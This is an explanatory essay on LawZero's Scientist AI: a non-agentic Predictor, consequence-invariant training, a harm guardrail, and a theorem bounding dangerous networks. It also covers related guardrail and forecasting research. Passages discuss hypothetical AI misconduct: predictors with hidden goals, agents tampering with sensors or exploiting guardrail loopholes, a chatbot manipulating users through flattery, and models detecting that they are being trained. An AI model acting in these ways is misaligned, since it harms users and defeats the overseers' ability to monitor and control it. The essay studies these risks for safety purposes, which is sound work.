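Bengio and colleagues call Q honest if it approximates this posterior, so an honest answer in this sense can be wrong. The posterior can approach the truth only if at least one causal model under consideration is correct and the data keep adding information about which one it is. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to steer the system, and that the mechanism behind any future event already operated in some past event. A forecast of next week's flood can then use what the model learned from old floods. The condition on mechanisms seems easy to meet in physics and harder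 to meet in politics or financial markets, where people change their behaviour as they learn.

The paper argues that a model trained on truth values need not lose the fluency of a language model. To estimate the probability that a known source continued an unfinished sentence with a particular word, the Predictor can treat "the source wrote one of the completions that begin with this word" as a single true-or-false statement and estimate the probability that it is true. Repeating this for every word in the vocabulary gives a next-word predictor. A Predictor that fits contextualized text well must therefore contain roughly the same information as a language model, though the paper does not show that existing training methods can achieve such a fit.

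This argument also means that the Predictor could imitate people if asked. A user could ask what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD, and an accurate answer would amount to instructions. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore propose a public interface that accepts only factually worded questions and refuses questions about how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers would probably cause harm.

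### The Explainer

A single pass through the network gives a quick estimate, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. For a more careful answer, the system uses a second trained model, the Explainer. It proposes a small set of hidden statements that bear on the question, and Q estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system repeats this with several sets and averages the resulting answers. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. Q can estimate how likely each step is to be true, and a good sketch may justify more confidence than Q's quick estimate. The process resembles the written reasoning of current language models, except that each step is a statement with its own probability.

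In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and Q the estimator, and only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator evaluates them properly. They compare this with proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison is less reassuring when an argument is missing than when it is bad. If the Explainer never proposes the statement that would change the answer, Q does not evaluate it, and the result depends on whether Q's quick estimate already took it into account.

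Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its hidden statements. Without this rule, the model could explain what the Flat Earth Society wrote by what its members had written before, much as a language model predicts text from other text, and never estimate the shape of the Earth. The rule forces Q to assign a probability to the claim itself, which training then adjusts along with the others. This is how Q gets any training on claims worded as plain fact in subjects such as history, where hardly any record is a measurement or a proof.

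### Two sources that disagree

Suppose the archive of the river town holds two documents about April 1931. The local newspaper reports that the river flooded the town, while a report by the company that owned the dam says that the town stayed dry that month. These statements contradict each other, so a model cannot treat both as facts. After contextualization, one record is that the newspaper reported a flood and the other is that the company said the town stayed dry, and both records are true.

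To explain either document, the Explainer must propose the hidden statement "The river flooded the town in April 1931". It also proposes "The company was trying to sell the dam that year". Before seeing the documents, Q assigns probability 0.2 to the flood and 0.5 to the sale. It estimates that the newspaper would report a flood with probability 0.8 if one happened and 0.05 if not. If the town stayed dry, the company would say so with probability 0.9. If the town flooded, the company would still say it stayed dry with probability 0.9 if it was trying to sell the dam and 0.1 if it wasn't, which averages to 0.5.

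| | Prior | Newspaper reports a flood | Company reports no flood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town flooded | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 69% |
| The town stayed dry | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 31% |

The newspaper's report alone would raise the probability of a flood from 0.2 to 0.8. The company's denial lowers it only to 0.69, because the company might have denied a flood even if one had happened.

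The hidden statement about the sale explains that discount. The two documents raise the probability of a sale from 0.5 to about 0.78, since a sale would explain why the company contradicted the newspaper. In samples where the company was selling, its denial carries no information and the flood's probability stays at 0.80, but in the other samples the denial is strong evidence and the probability falls to 0.31. The average of the two, weighted by 0.78 and 0.22, is again 0.69. The system can return the statement about the sale along with this number, so that a historian can look for evidence of a sale.

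Suppose the archive also holds a log in which the bridge gauge read 6.2 metres on 14 April. If such a reading is nine times as likely with a flood as without one, the probability rises to 0.95. Someone still has to decide how to classify the log. A reading from an automatic instrument is a measurement, but a number the gauge keeper wrote in a notebook is arguably a communication act, in which case the model should allow for the keeper having misread the gauge.

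Repetition is harder to handle. If fifty websites retell the newspaper's story and the model treats them as independent sources, it will assign the flood a probability close to 1. To weigh the reports correctly, the model needs another hidden statement, that the websites copied the newspaper. Dates and source names in the records make the copying easier to detect, but the rule about "X is true" does not require the Explainer to propose that statement.

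### What the training signal rewards

No record in this example establishes whether the town flooded, except possibly the gauge log. The training signal comes from how well Q's probabilities account for the records. With the numbers above, Q gives the newspaper's report a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, for a log loss of 1.61. If Q had put the chance of a flood at 0.3, the report's probability would have been 0.275 and the loss 1.29. So the newspaper's record pushes the flood estimate up, while the company's pushes it down. Fitting the newspaper's report alone would push the estimate to 1. The prior prevents this, together with all the other records about floods, newspapers and dam companies that the same beliefs have to fit.

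The log score is only an illustration, because Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a formula. They require an objective J(Q) that is never negative and equals zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question, and they describe training as removing inconsistencies between Q's probabilities and the data. Training uses a fixed dataset, and they forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of a released prediction. Much of the safety argument depends on this condition, which is called consequence-invariant training. People may record later events, including those the system's answers influenced, but only in a larger dataset for a later training run.

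The right answers in this scheme therefore have several sources.

| Part of the training | What settles the right answer | Kind of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of code, proved statements | Running the program or checking the proof | Verifiable |
| Measurements | The instrument's reading | World-revealed, already on record |
| "Source S said X" | The source document | World-revealed, already on record |
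| Whether a sentence counts as a fact or as a communication act | The contextualization program and its designers | Partly human judgement |
| Whether X is true, if nobody measured, computed or proved it | Fit with all the other records, given the prior | None directly; rests on assumptions |

The last row contains most of the questions people would want to ask. The paper puts people's intentions and beliefs there permanently, because nobody can observe them, only infer their probability. Such questions still have a definite posterior, but nobody can look it up to check Q's answer.

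### The case for accuracy

The accuracy argument is meant to show that Q gets close to the posterior anyway. Bengio and colleagues worry most about confident falsehoods, so they define a standard called epistemic caution. Q fails it at level ρ on a question if Q's probability is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.1, Q fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that the share of such failures among the questions people actually ask shrinks towards zero as training continues.

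The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that Q converges to the posterior on those questions. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between Q and the posterior, and convergence makes such gaps rare. Achieving convergence is the difficult part, and it depends on enough computing power and a training method that works. Even with convergence, the result holds on average over questions, so an unusual question may still get an overconfident answer.

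If developers could bound the remaining error, they could use the Predictor for decisions about risk even when it is not exact. For example, if the error is at most 0.03 and the Predictor gives an action a 0.69 chance of causing harm, the posterior lies between 0.66 and 0.72. A guardrail that blocks anything above a 0.75 chance of harm could then allow the action, but one that blocks anything above 0.70 should not. The paper leaves measuring this error to future work.

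Convergence helps only if the hidden statements mean what they appear to mean. The argument that they do rests on two assumptions. One is that the best explanations of the data will usually involve facts about the world. If a chemical compound really has some property, that one fact explains what many authors wrote about it in many contexts, while a model that only tracks who says what must explain each context separately. People's beliefs also tend to have causes in the world, so a causal model that includes those causes should predict what people say better than one that starts from the beliefs.

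This is plausible for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful. It is less convincing where a shared belief would explain the records about as compactly as a fact. Generations of writers agreed with Ptolemy that the Sun circles the Earth, and a good explanation is that they learned astronomy from the same books. A model needs observations of the sky to tell whether that explanation is correct or Ptolemy was right. Factual explanations probably do better in fields where more has been measured.

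The other assumption is that plain factual wording keeps its meaning outside science. In physics or computing, the Predictor trains on many statements in that wording that are backed by measurements or program outputs. In history and politics, it trains almost entirely on attributed claims, so it could learn that "X is true" means something like "reputable sources say X", which would fit the records nearly as well. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words express both the fact and the content of the claim across subjects, authors and languages, so a second meaning would make the model more complicated and would be justified only if it explained the data better. They also cite existing models' good grasp of language. The Predictor would not start from one of those models, so that evidence helps only if training on contextualized data produces a similar grasp.

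The paper treats both assumptions as premises that need testing. It suggests comparing answers to the same question in factual and attributed wording, checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and trying factual wording on topics that the training data cover mainly through people's claims. An especially informative version would withhold the measurements for a topic where popular belief is wrong. A Predictor that has learned what "true" means should then at least be unsure, whereas one that has learned to report reputable opinion would repeat the mistake. Neither result would fully settle whether a model's answers match what it has worked out internally. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge, and the paper says its design only partly solves it.

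### The version of February 2025

Bengio and colleagues originally divided Scientist AI differently, into a world model that would generate theories to explain the data and a separate inference machine that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The researchers expected the theories to be fairly easy for people to interpret, as scientific theories are.

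In the 2026 design, a single network answers every question, including those the Explainer generates. The causal theory stays mostly implicit in the network, and the Explainer states only the parts relevant to the question at hand. The system can therefore answer a question without first writing out a full theory of the world, but people can inspect only the parts the Explainer states.

The papers also differ in how they handle forecasts that influence events. The 2025 paper suggested asking what would happen in an imagined world where the Scientist AI did not exist or had no effect. In the later paper, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the system released a particular answer. The 2025 paper made its argument without equations, while the later paper contains definitions and theorems and separately labels the claims it supports only informally.

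The intended uses have changed less. In 2025 they were to help scientists with research, check the proposed actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. The paper argued that a system that only estimates probabilities could still help design experiments, so scientific discovery would not require an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### LawZero's progress

LawZero began at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025. It had US$30 million in funding at launch and more than US$35 million by that August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). In September,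 LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. The money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

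The technical work is less advanced than the funding might suggest. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. Any working version has to process a very large amount of text and decide, for each sentence, who is speaking and whether the content is a measurement. This presumably requires a capable language model, whose mistakes would end up in the records.

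Bengio and colleagues also do not want to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, although that would be the easiest way to give it knowledge, because such a model has already learned to imitate people, which contextualization is meant to prevent. Fornasiere and colleagues prefer to start from a randomly initialised network, arguing that coherent goals are very unlikely to arise by chance. The Predictor must then learn everything, including language, from contextualized data. As an intermediate step, the 2026 paper suggests training a pretrained model further with the new objective to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than ordinary models.

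In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no such experiment, nor any other that trained the Predictor. The page is incomplete, since it also omitted the 2026 paper. The one empirical study listed there tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, either by switching off some of the activity or by adding random noise, and asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often identify the sentence perfectly, and they could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Because developers switch off some activity during training, the researchers raise the possibility that a model could detect that it is being trained. The finding is relevant to AI safety generally, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

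MATS's *LawZero*, a call for research fellows for winter 2027, lists contextualization among the open projects. LawZero's researchers want to test whether splitting a body of text into statements with sources reduces a model's biased preferences when some of the text comes from unreliable agents. They are also studying how to estimate the uncertainty of partly trained models, so far in synthetic environments. In addition, they are looking for ways to approximate a posterior over hidden variables such as the source of a text.

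LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. They will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

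## The argument that such a predictor is safe

Any real training run stops before the Predictor matches the honest posterior, so people will always use an imperfect network. Most imperfections would only make its answers less accurate, but some combinations of errors could help bring about serious harm. Fornasiere and colleagues consider both the starting point and the ideal endpoint of training harmless, since a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals and the posterior contains no preferences about what happens. They write that the difficulty is ensuring the network does not acquire goals in between.

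In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the networks in between. They restrict what training may reward, add a guardrail that withholds risky answers, and bound the probability that training produces a network that is dangerous even with the guardrail in place.

### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training bars any training signal that depends on the effects of a released prediction. The ban applies to the score, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the choice among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. It covers both predicted and observed effects, whether good or bad. For example, developers could not train the Predictor to prevent floods, because that would give it a preference about outcomes.

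In the flood example, where Thursday's warning kept the town dry, Friday's gauge reading would therefore not affect the forecaster's score. The developers also could not release forecasts from two checkpoints and keep the checkpoint that did better. Taken strictly, the rule also stops a company from choosing between versions by how well they served customers, which is how companies normally improve their products.

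The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention, as if someone had set the published number by hand, and they let no training signal pass back through that number. They also suggest splitting the objective into two parts. One fits beliefs about the past to the data, and the other makes forecasts follow from those beliefs without letting forecast errors change the beliefs. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that the Predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing the change does not improve its training score.

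### Symmetry between equally likely futures

The paper also gives a mathematical version of the rule. Imagine a list of every possible future with its prior probability. A relabelling, written σ, swaps futures that are equally likely and leaves the past alone. For example, it might swap heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Each question then has a counterpart about the swapped futures, and a Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives both the same answer under every such relabelling:

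Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The posterior has this property because it is a ratio of prior probabilities, which the relabelling preserves, and because the data come from the past. An objective that rewards particular outcomes does not have this property. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but one scores higher because releasing its answers makes heads more likely. Swapping heads and tails would make the other Predictor score higher, whereas a symmetric objective would still rank the two in the same order.

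Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be symmetric, but not every network produced during training, because a randomly initialised network makes asymmetric errors. They acknowledge that the requirement is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule remains open.

The main example is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, except that it never goes below 0.25 or above 0.75. Any forecast in that range becomes correct once published, so accuracy does not determine which one to publish. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 10 with correct forecasts, by publishing 0.75 whenever the marker is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

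Symmetry rules this out. Swapping left and right turns position 5 into position −5, so the forecast probabilities of a right step at those two positions must add up to 1. Steering to 10 requires 0.75 at both, which adds up to 1.5. But steering to 0 requires 0.25 at position 5 and 0.75 at −5, which add up to 1, so the symmetry doesn't rule out steering to a target that it leaves in place. The paper rules out such targets too in a variant where the marker starts at a random point on a ring, because rotating the ring moves every position.

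The protection also depends on how many relabellings the Predictor's language can express. If the town has a 0.2 chance of flooding, no relabelling can swap "the town floods" with "the town stays dry", because they are not equally likely. A relabelling could swap the flood with some collection of dry futures that also totals 0.2, but this helps only if the Predictor can be asked about that collection. The paper does not analyse how often it can. The most worrying harms, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, have no obvious equally likely counterpart, so the symmetry seems to give much weaker protection for predictions about politics than for predictions about coin tosses.

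### The guardrail rule

A Predictor without preferences could still give an answer that leads to harm. The designers therefore specify a harmful event, H, and the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount, α. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

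Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that doubles the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.31 also adds one percentage point, but it raises the log-odds by only about 0.05, so the guardrail releases it.

The rule treats abstaining as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about synthesising a poison, but not for a flood warning, where failing to warn people can kill them. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis. The rule also leaves the choice of H to people. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They think an imperfect definition can work here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis.

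The guardrail takes consequences into account in explicit code that people can audit. It can also check actions proposed by other systems. In Lu and Bengio's example, an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with limits set in advance.

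### Dangerous predictors and the bound

Because the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a Predictor that underestimates harm can pass its own check. The paper therefore uses the ideal posterior to define danger. A Predictor is *dangerous* if, according to that posterior, running it behind the guardrail for the whole deployment raises the log-odds of H by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with never answering.

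There are two thresholds because small risks can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds and the increases add up, the total is 10, enough to raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. Even the exact posterior could exceed A_safe this way while every answer satisfies the rule. Bengio and colleagues treat the exact posterior's safety over a whole deployment as a separate condition that developers must check or assume.

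The main result, Theorem 5.26, groups Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, each containing networks that are about equally far from the posterior according to the training objective. It uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

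By the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell at every step of training. If C_bad were 50, for example, that probability would be at most 50 × R_shell.

| Loss band | Dangerous per billion random networks | Limit after training, per billion | Share of training runs in the band | Contribution, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
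| Middle | 4 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Low | 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |

The contributions add up to 125 per billion. R_shell is 4 per billion, from the middle band, so the theorem's bound is 50 × 4 = 200 per billion, which is simpler but looser. The proof is the same calculation in symbols. The probability of danger at step t is the sum, over all bands B, of the share of runs in B times the dangerous share within B:

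P_t(danger) = Σ P_t(danger | B) × P_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell

The last step holds because the shares of runs add up to 1. The theorem restricts only how much training changes the mix of dangerous and harmless networks at a given loss, so training may move networks from high loss to low loss at any speed.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

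The 2026 paper illustrates this with a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Causing it takes 100 crucial turns of conversation with each user, and the Predictor must wrongly approve the chatbot's reply on all 10,000 turns. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the one-in-100 figure illustrative and stress that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the share of Predictors that actually make the whole pattern of errors.

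That caveat matters a lot, because one network's errors often share a cause. Suppose one Predictor in a million rates flattery as harmless, and the chatbot does its damage through flattery. That single mistake could cause all 10,000 errors. About one in a million Predictors would then be dangerous, however many turns the harm required.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. In the simplest case, the errors of the Predictors in a band are equally likely to point in any direction in a d-dimensional space, and a Predictor can cause harm only if an unusually large share of its squared error lies in m particular directions. The average share is m/d. If d = 10,000 and m = 100, the average is 1%, and by the paper's formula the chance of a share above 10% is less than 10^−313. Even if training multiplied this chance by 10^43, it would still be negligible. The bound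 can therefore stay small when C_bad is very large, provided dangerous Predictors are rare enough.

Real networks do not spread their errors so evenly. Some changes to a network barely affect its loss, and networks that differ in those ways can make up most of a band. If some of these changes cause harmful errors, dangerous Predictors may be common, and according to the appendix, its estimate can then fail. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight, so that errors on them raise the loss.

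Another difficulty with the chatbot example is that the Predictor only has to fail to block the chatbot's manipulation, whereas manipulating people through its own answers would take a good deal of coordination. An untrained network might put the chance of harm at about 0.5 whether or not a reply goes out. Its estimates would then show no increase in risk, so the guardrail would approve every reply. If the chatbot is harmful, most untrained networks could count as dangerous, which would push R_shell close to 1 and make the bound useless. A guardrail that blocked any reply with a high absolute risk would avoid this failure. The appendix also gives a version of the bound that weights each band by how often training runs are in it, so the earliest networks stop counting once training has moved past them.

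### Why training might not favour them

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariant training. With no reward for causing harm, training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if their gradients (the slopes that training follows) were unusual. They suggest testing whether, among networks with similar losses, gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm predict which networks are dangerous. If so, C_bad could be large.

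The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, and the bound follows by algebra. If C_bad is as large as 1/R_shell, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The argument therefore depends on the informal reasons for thinking that both numbers are favourable.

Research on why neural networks generalise offers some indirect evidence. According to the *volume hypothesis*, training finds good solutions mainly because they fill more of the space of possible parameters than bad ones with the same training loss. If training samples fairly from the networks at a given loss, C_bad should be close to 1. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found that overfitted networks occupied smaller regions of this space, which fits the hypothesis. But they think its strongest form, in which training samples exactly from a Bayesian posterior,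 is probably false for real networks.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares random sampling with gradient-based training more directly. It uses a method from statistical physics to estimate how many small binary networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Trained networks generally did better on test data than randomly sampled ones, but their advantage shrank as the training set grew. So training can favour a property that its score does not measure, in this case good generalisation, though apparently less so with more data. The result may not carry over to dangerous patterns of error in much larger networks.

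The volume hypothesis is less reassuring if simple functions fill more of the parameter space, because a Predictor with one simple bias, such as trusting flattery, should then be far more common than one with 10,000 unrelated errors. In that case, evidence that training draws fairly from that space would support a small C_bad but cast doubt on the smallest estimates of R_shell.

### Measuring the two terms

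Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, and propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not prove it. If a test of a million randomly chosen networks found no dangerous ones, standard statistics would put the dangerous share below about three in a million with 95% confidence, a bound far above 10^−20,000. Dangerous networks are also hard to recognise, because the definition relies on a posterior that nobody can calculate exactly.

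A further problem is that random initialisation almost never produces an accurate network. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Their method can underestimate such probabilities, and the figure covers only the region around one trained network, so accurate networks as a whole are more common. But the estimate suggests that we can learn little about the networks people would use by studying random ones, because dangerous networks could be extremely rare among all random networks and still make up most of the accurate ones.

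R_shell accounts for this by comparing only networks with similar losses. That makes the claim the right one, but it still can't be tested, because nobody can draw enough accurate networks at random to count the dangerous ones. Researchers would have to study trained networks instead. Training may already have changed the proportion of dangerous ones, so researchers would struggle to tell whether they were common to begin with.

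Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, and the posterior is safe behind its guardrail over a whole deployment, then the Predictor is safe in the limit. This argument does not depend on any claim about how training changes the mix of networks, but it does not cover a network that has not yet come close to the posterior.

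They also reply to the worry that a network might hide an optimiser with its own goals. They argue that to cause harm, such an optimiser would have to either appear in the Explainer's stated reasons or keep making coordinated errors on safety questions. Those errors would raise the loss, and the rarity argument already covers them. They add that if the evidence did point to a hidden malicious agent, an honest Predictor would raise its estimate of harm, making the guardrail more cautious. The first reply assumes that coordinated errors are rare, so it adds little for a reader who doubts that.

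### Harms outside the guarantee

The theorem covers harm that comes from the Predictor's own misalignment, but not harm by people who misuse an honest Predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the guarantee concerns harm that an AI does "of its own accord". He also said that people using AI to concentrate power was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent loss of control.

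The guarantee also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power. If the dataset contains no sign that a chemical is toxic, the posterior may rate its release as safe, and a Predictor that gives the same answer is not dangerous by the paper's definition. The paper assumes that nobody has selected the data or the prior to steer the system. A skewed prior would distort the standard that defines danger, so the theorem could not be used to detect the skew. The guarantee also doesn't cover several interacting Predictors, whose answers might be safe individually but harmful in combination.

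Agentic scaffolds built around the Predictor need their own safety case. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique of the group's earlier work, argues that a predictor lacks goals only if it has no such scaffold, and that keeping it without one depends on a commitment by whoever governs the system. The 2026 paper analyses only a scaffold that releases or withholds answers. Lu and Bengio therefore treat Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside access controls, independent checks and monitoring.

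### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), addressed one of the excluded problems, the gap between the posterior and the real world. The paper asks how to limit the risk of an action when several theories fit the data and nobody knows which is right. It compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is correct. A majority vote can fail if the correct member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct member's.

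Only plausible theories are considered, because an implausible one should not be enough to block an action. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent proposes opening the dam's gates, and four theories give different probabilities that this will flood the town.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of a flood under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
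| C | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average risk estimate, weighted by posterior probability, is about 0.07. A guardrail that blocks anything above 0.10 would allow the action, even though the risk is 0.40 if theory C is true. The cautious method ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a set fraction of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With a fraction of 0.05, it keeps A, B and C, whose highest estimate is 0.40, so the guardrail blocks the action. With a fraction of 0.01, it also keeps D, and the highest estimate rises to 0.90.

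In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this cautious estimate, provided the fraction is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. This holds even when the agent's actions affect which data it sees. They also proved a simpler result for independent data drawn from a fixed source. After enough observations, the true risk is no higher than the estimate from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and estimated harm.

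Both results require the true theory to have some prior probability, and a small prior makes the guardrail very cautious. If a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to state it, a true theory that takes 20 bits has a prior of about one in a million. For 95% confidence, the fraction must then be below about 5 in 100 million, so theories with almost no support could block an action.

They tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high, to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. Each of 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 turns. With a small fraction, the guardrail rejected nearly every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a fraction near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. A guardrail based on the ordinary average allowed no explosions when the limit on risk was strict, but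 many when it was looser. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions with that much risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The 2026 paper's separate threshold for a whole deployment addresses this accumulation of risk.

The cautious method may also help when an agent can tamper with the evidence. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when a sensor records it. They fit the data equally well until the sensor fails, so if the fraction is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any data distinguish the theories.

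The 2024 results bound the risk in the real world, assuming that the guardrail can calculate the posterior. The 2026 theorem takes the posterior as the standard and bounds the chance that a trained network departs from it dangerously. The two can't be combined straightforwardly, because the 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, which approximates the average over theories, rather than the most cautious plausible estimate. The 2024 paper also lists the error of a learned estimator as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent proposing the actions learns to exploit loopholes in the estimator.

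## Forecasters trained on how events turn out

Several groups outside LawZero already train language models to estimate the probabilities of future events, then score the estimates against what happened. Their method is less ambitious than Scientist AI. They start from an ordinary pretrained model, ask it about one event at a time, and use reinforcement learning to make its better forecasts more likely.

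Training on how events turn out is attractive mainly because it supplies right answers in fields that no proof checker or unit test covers. Newspapers report election results, court rulings and company earnings whether or not anyone is training a model. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues call this free supervision and contrast it with using a second language model as a judge. A judge that reads the same articles as the forecaster can only offer another opinion about them, while later news reports contain information the forecaster did not have.

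Waiting for events to happen would slow training, so most projects use past events and hide the recorded outcomes from the model. Forecasts can't change these outcomes, so this part of the training meets the condition that Bengio and colleagues set for Scientist AI.

### From a question to an update

*Future-as-Label* uses a collection of news articles published up to a chosen past date. An automated pipeline uses those articles to write a yes-or-no question about a later event, such as whether two companies will complete a merger by 15 November. The model reads the question and the earlier articles, then makes four forecasts, each with written reasoning followed by a probability. A separate model, which never sees the forecasts, then reads later articles and decides whether the merger went through.

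Suppose the evidence available on the chosen date justified a probability of 0.7 that the merger would go through, and the model's four forecasts were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the merger goes through, their Brier losses are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.075. Each forecast's *advantage*, its weight in the update, is the mean loss minus its own loss.

| Forecast | Advantage if the merger goes through | Advantage if it fails | Average advantage at a true chance of 0.7 | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
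|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

If this merger goes through, training favours the forecast of 0.9, but over many similar questions the forecast of 0.7 gains most.

The last column shows the result under standard GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The four losses are closer together when the merger goes through than when it fails, so the division magnifies their differences more. The penalty for a confident mistake, originally much larger than the gain from being confidently right, becomes only slightly larger. Training therefore favours a forecast of 0.9 even though the true chance is 0.7.

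*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. The model trained with standard GRPO gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Training with a proper scoring rule can therefore still produce overconfident probabilities if the update procedure distorts the rule's penalties. *Future-as-Label* leaves out the division.

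### What the training achieved

The 2025 study trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, the researchers chose a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because a second pass would make it overfit to outcomes it had already learned.

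*Future-as-Label* trained a larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B, on a smaller set of 5,120 generated questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The test questions had later dates, and 293 of them came from the forecasting website Metaculus, where people had written them independently.

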